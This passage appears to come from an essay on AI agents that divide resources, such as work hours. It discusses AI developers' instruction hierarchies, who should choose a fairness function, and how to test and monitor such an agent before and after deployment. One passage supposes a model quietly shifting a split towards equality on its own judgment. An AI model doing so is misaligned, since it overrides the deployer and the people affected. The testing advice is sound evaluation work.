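OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with a few root rules first, then OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that context can override. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude", partly because it trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That argument doesn't apply well to allocation, because the people who lose out are often not customers. An employee who gets no training, or a family whose benefit claim comes last, can't switch to a competitor.

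The document's examples include a developer who has the model oppose affirmative action, which is close to a distributive question. OpenAI permits this and acknowledges that the end user may not know about it. It also sets limits, including a commitment not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Because every limited budget excludes somebody, it's unclear how far this commitment applies to ordinary allocation.

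OpenAI also prohibits its models from adopting goals of their own, including acting as enforcers of morality. A model that quietly moved a split towards equality because equality seemed fairer would break this rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the same point about benefiting humanity, which is the company's goal but not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

If the prompt just says "be fair", the Model Spec's rules on ambiguity apply. OpenAI wants agents to settle the most consequential uncertainties about a user's goals and values when agreeing the scope of a task, and to ask before potentially costly actions if the intent is unclear. For the 100-unit problem, that could mean asking whether "fair" refers to equal units or equal welfare. Asking takes little effort and would prevent one common misreading, which a fairness rule in the Model Spec wouldn't necessarily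 do. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi notes that an earlier revision changed its language on fairness from "encourage" to "uphold", and neither verb specifies whether units or welfare should be equal.

Anthropic compares an operator (a business or individual building on Claude) to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. By that test, "give the extra hours to the longest-serving staff first" looks acceptable, while "give the fewest hours to anyone who has complained" would need a lot of justification.

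The document also separates principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from people whose interests it should merely take into account. Most recipients of an allocation are in the second group. In Anthropic's example of a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing them. That example doesn't fit an impartial allocator very well, because the allocator has to give proper weight to people who can't instruct it, and the operator's instructions have to specify that weight.

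These documents describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way, so any limit the documents set also needs testing. The rules can change too, and OpenAI last revised its document in August 2026, though the main changes listed in its release notes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, not who has authority over the model.

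### Who should choose the function

A deployer may choose the welfare function, but that doesn't mean it should choose alone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find principles that people can endorse as fair despite their lasting disagreement about morality, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. On this view, proving that maximin is correct would not entitle anyone to impose it.

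Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, look to the theory of voting and collective decisions for ways to combine what different people want. Choosing rho is an unusually easy case. Suppose five people's favourite values are 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3, and each person likes a value less the further it is from their favourite. The middle value, 0, beats any alternative in a majority vote, so Arrow's theorem isn't an obstacle.

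People can vote for the rho that gives them the largest share. If a group contains only A's and B's, the A's do best when rho is 1 and the B's do best under maximin, so the majority type picks an extreme. Voting before anyone knows their conversion rate would help, but employees usually have a fair idea of which type they are.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than aim at anyone's preferences or an aggregate of everybody's. This seems the most useful starting point for allocators, because many of their roles already have standards. A hardship fund, for example, has published criteria, and the welfare function should express them. Where the standards are disputed, people still need a procedure for settling them, which raises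 the questions about voting again.

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, studies how to build models that can serve people with different values. One form of this is steerable pluralism, in which a model can adopt a particular perspective when asked. Sorensen finds that current instruction tuning makes models worse at steering to subjective judgments. Models without it steer better but follow instructions poorly. His alternative training method improves both steering and instruction following. An allocator needs both abilities, but this work doesn't settle who should choose, since a steerable model is useful whoever does.

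Leaving the function partly unspecified could be an advantage. Stanczak and colleagues describe the gaps in a model's objectives as both a flaw for engineers to remove and an opportunity to involve the people affected. That is attractive if someone asks those people, but otherwise the model uses its default.

For an ordinary workplace allocator, it might be enough for the deployer to propose a function, show the staff example divisions, including the least favourable ones, and let them object before the agent starts. People can judge "you would get 37 hours and she would get 63" much more easily than "rho = −1".

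### A check before deployment

Suppose an agent divides 100 hours of machine time a week between A and B, and the deployer has chosen rho = −1. The first step is to write down the full target: who counts, what measures their welfare, where zero lies on that measure, over what period, and the value of rho. With A's conversion rate at 3, the correct split is about 37 hours for A and 63 for B.

The next step is to set a tolerance before seeing any results. An agent that ignores the instruction and splits the hours evenly still achieves 93 percent of the highest possible W here, so a pass mark of 90 percent would be useless. A mark of 98 percent rules out the even split, but an agent that gives A 43 hours would still pass, even though B gets about a tenth less than the correct share. It is therefore worth adding a limit for each person, such as no more than 3 hours below the correct share. It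 also helps to include some problems with a sixfold rate, because the even split scores only 85 percent on them.

The test problems should vary the names, the order, the units and which person has the better rate. Chen and colleagues recommend holding some variations back, so that nobody can tune the agent to them. They also propose checking whether the agent gives the same answer whatever the payoffs, which can indicate that it has recognised a standard game and is playing it "fairly". This check would be misleading for a Nash allocator, whose correct answer is an even split whatever the payoffs, unless some of the problems give person A welfare from another source.

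Some of the unseen tasks should look like the real work, with messy descriptions instead of stated rates. If other people or agents can respond to the allocator, the test should include several rounds of interaction with them.

If an agent passes 60 independent problems without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 5 percent. It would have to pass about 300 without a failure to lower that figure to 1 percent. Rewordings of a single problem don't count as independent, since an agent that gets one right will often get the others right too.

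A pass should apply only to the system that was tested. Chen and colleagues define a "deployment envelope" as the model version, system prompt, tools, domain and decision rights, and would require a new test when the model, prompt, tools or domain changes. They suggest that developers who disclose and test this way could receive some legal protection if a model later causes harm, or that insurers could demand certification. Either would give companies a reason to test, but B would benefit only if the test used the right target.

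After launch, the deployer should log each division with the welfare estimates behind it, and have ordinary code recalculate the division. If the code can do that every time, it may as well make the division itself, and the deployer can concentrate on monitoring the estimates. For machine time, the deployer would compare how much work the agent expected from A and B with how much they got done. People with low estimates need particular attention because under some functions they also get few hours, which leaves little evidence to show that the estimate was wrong.
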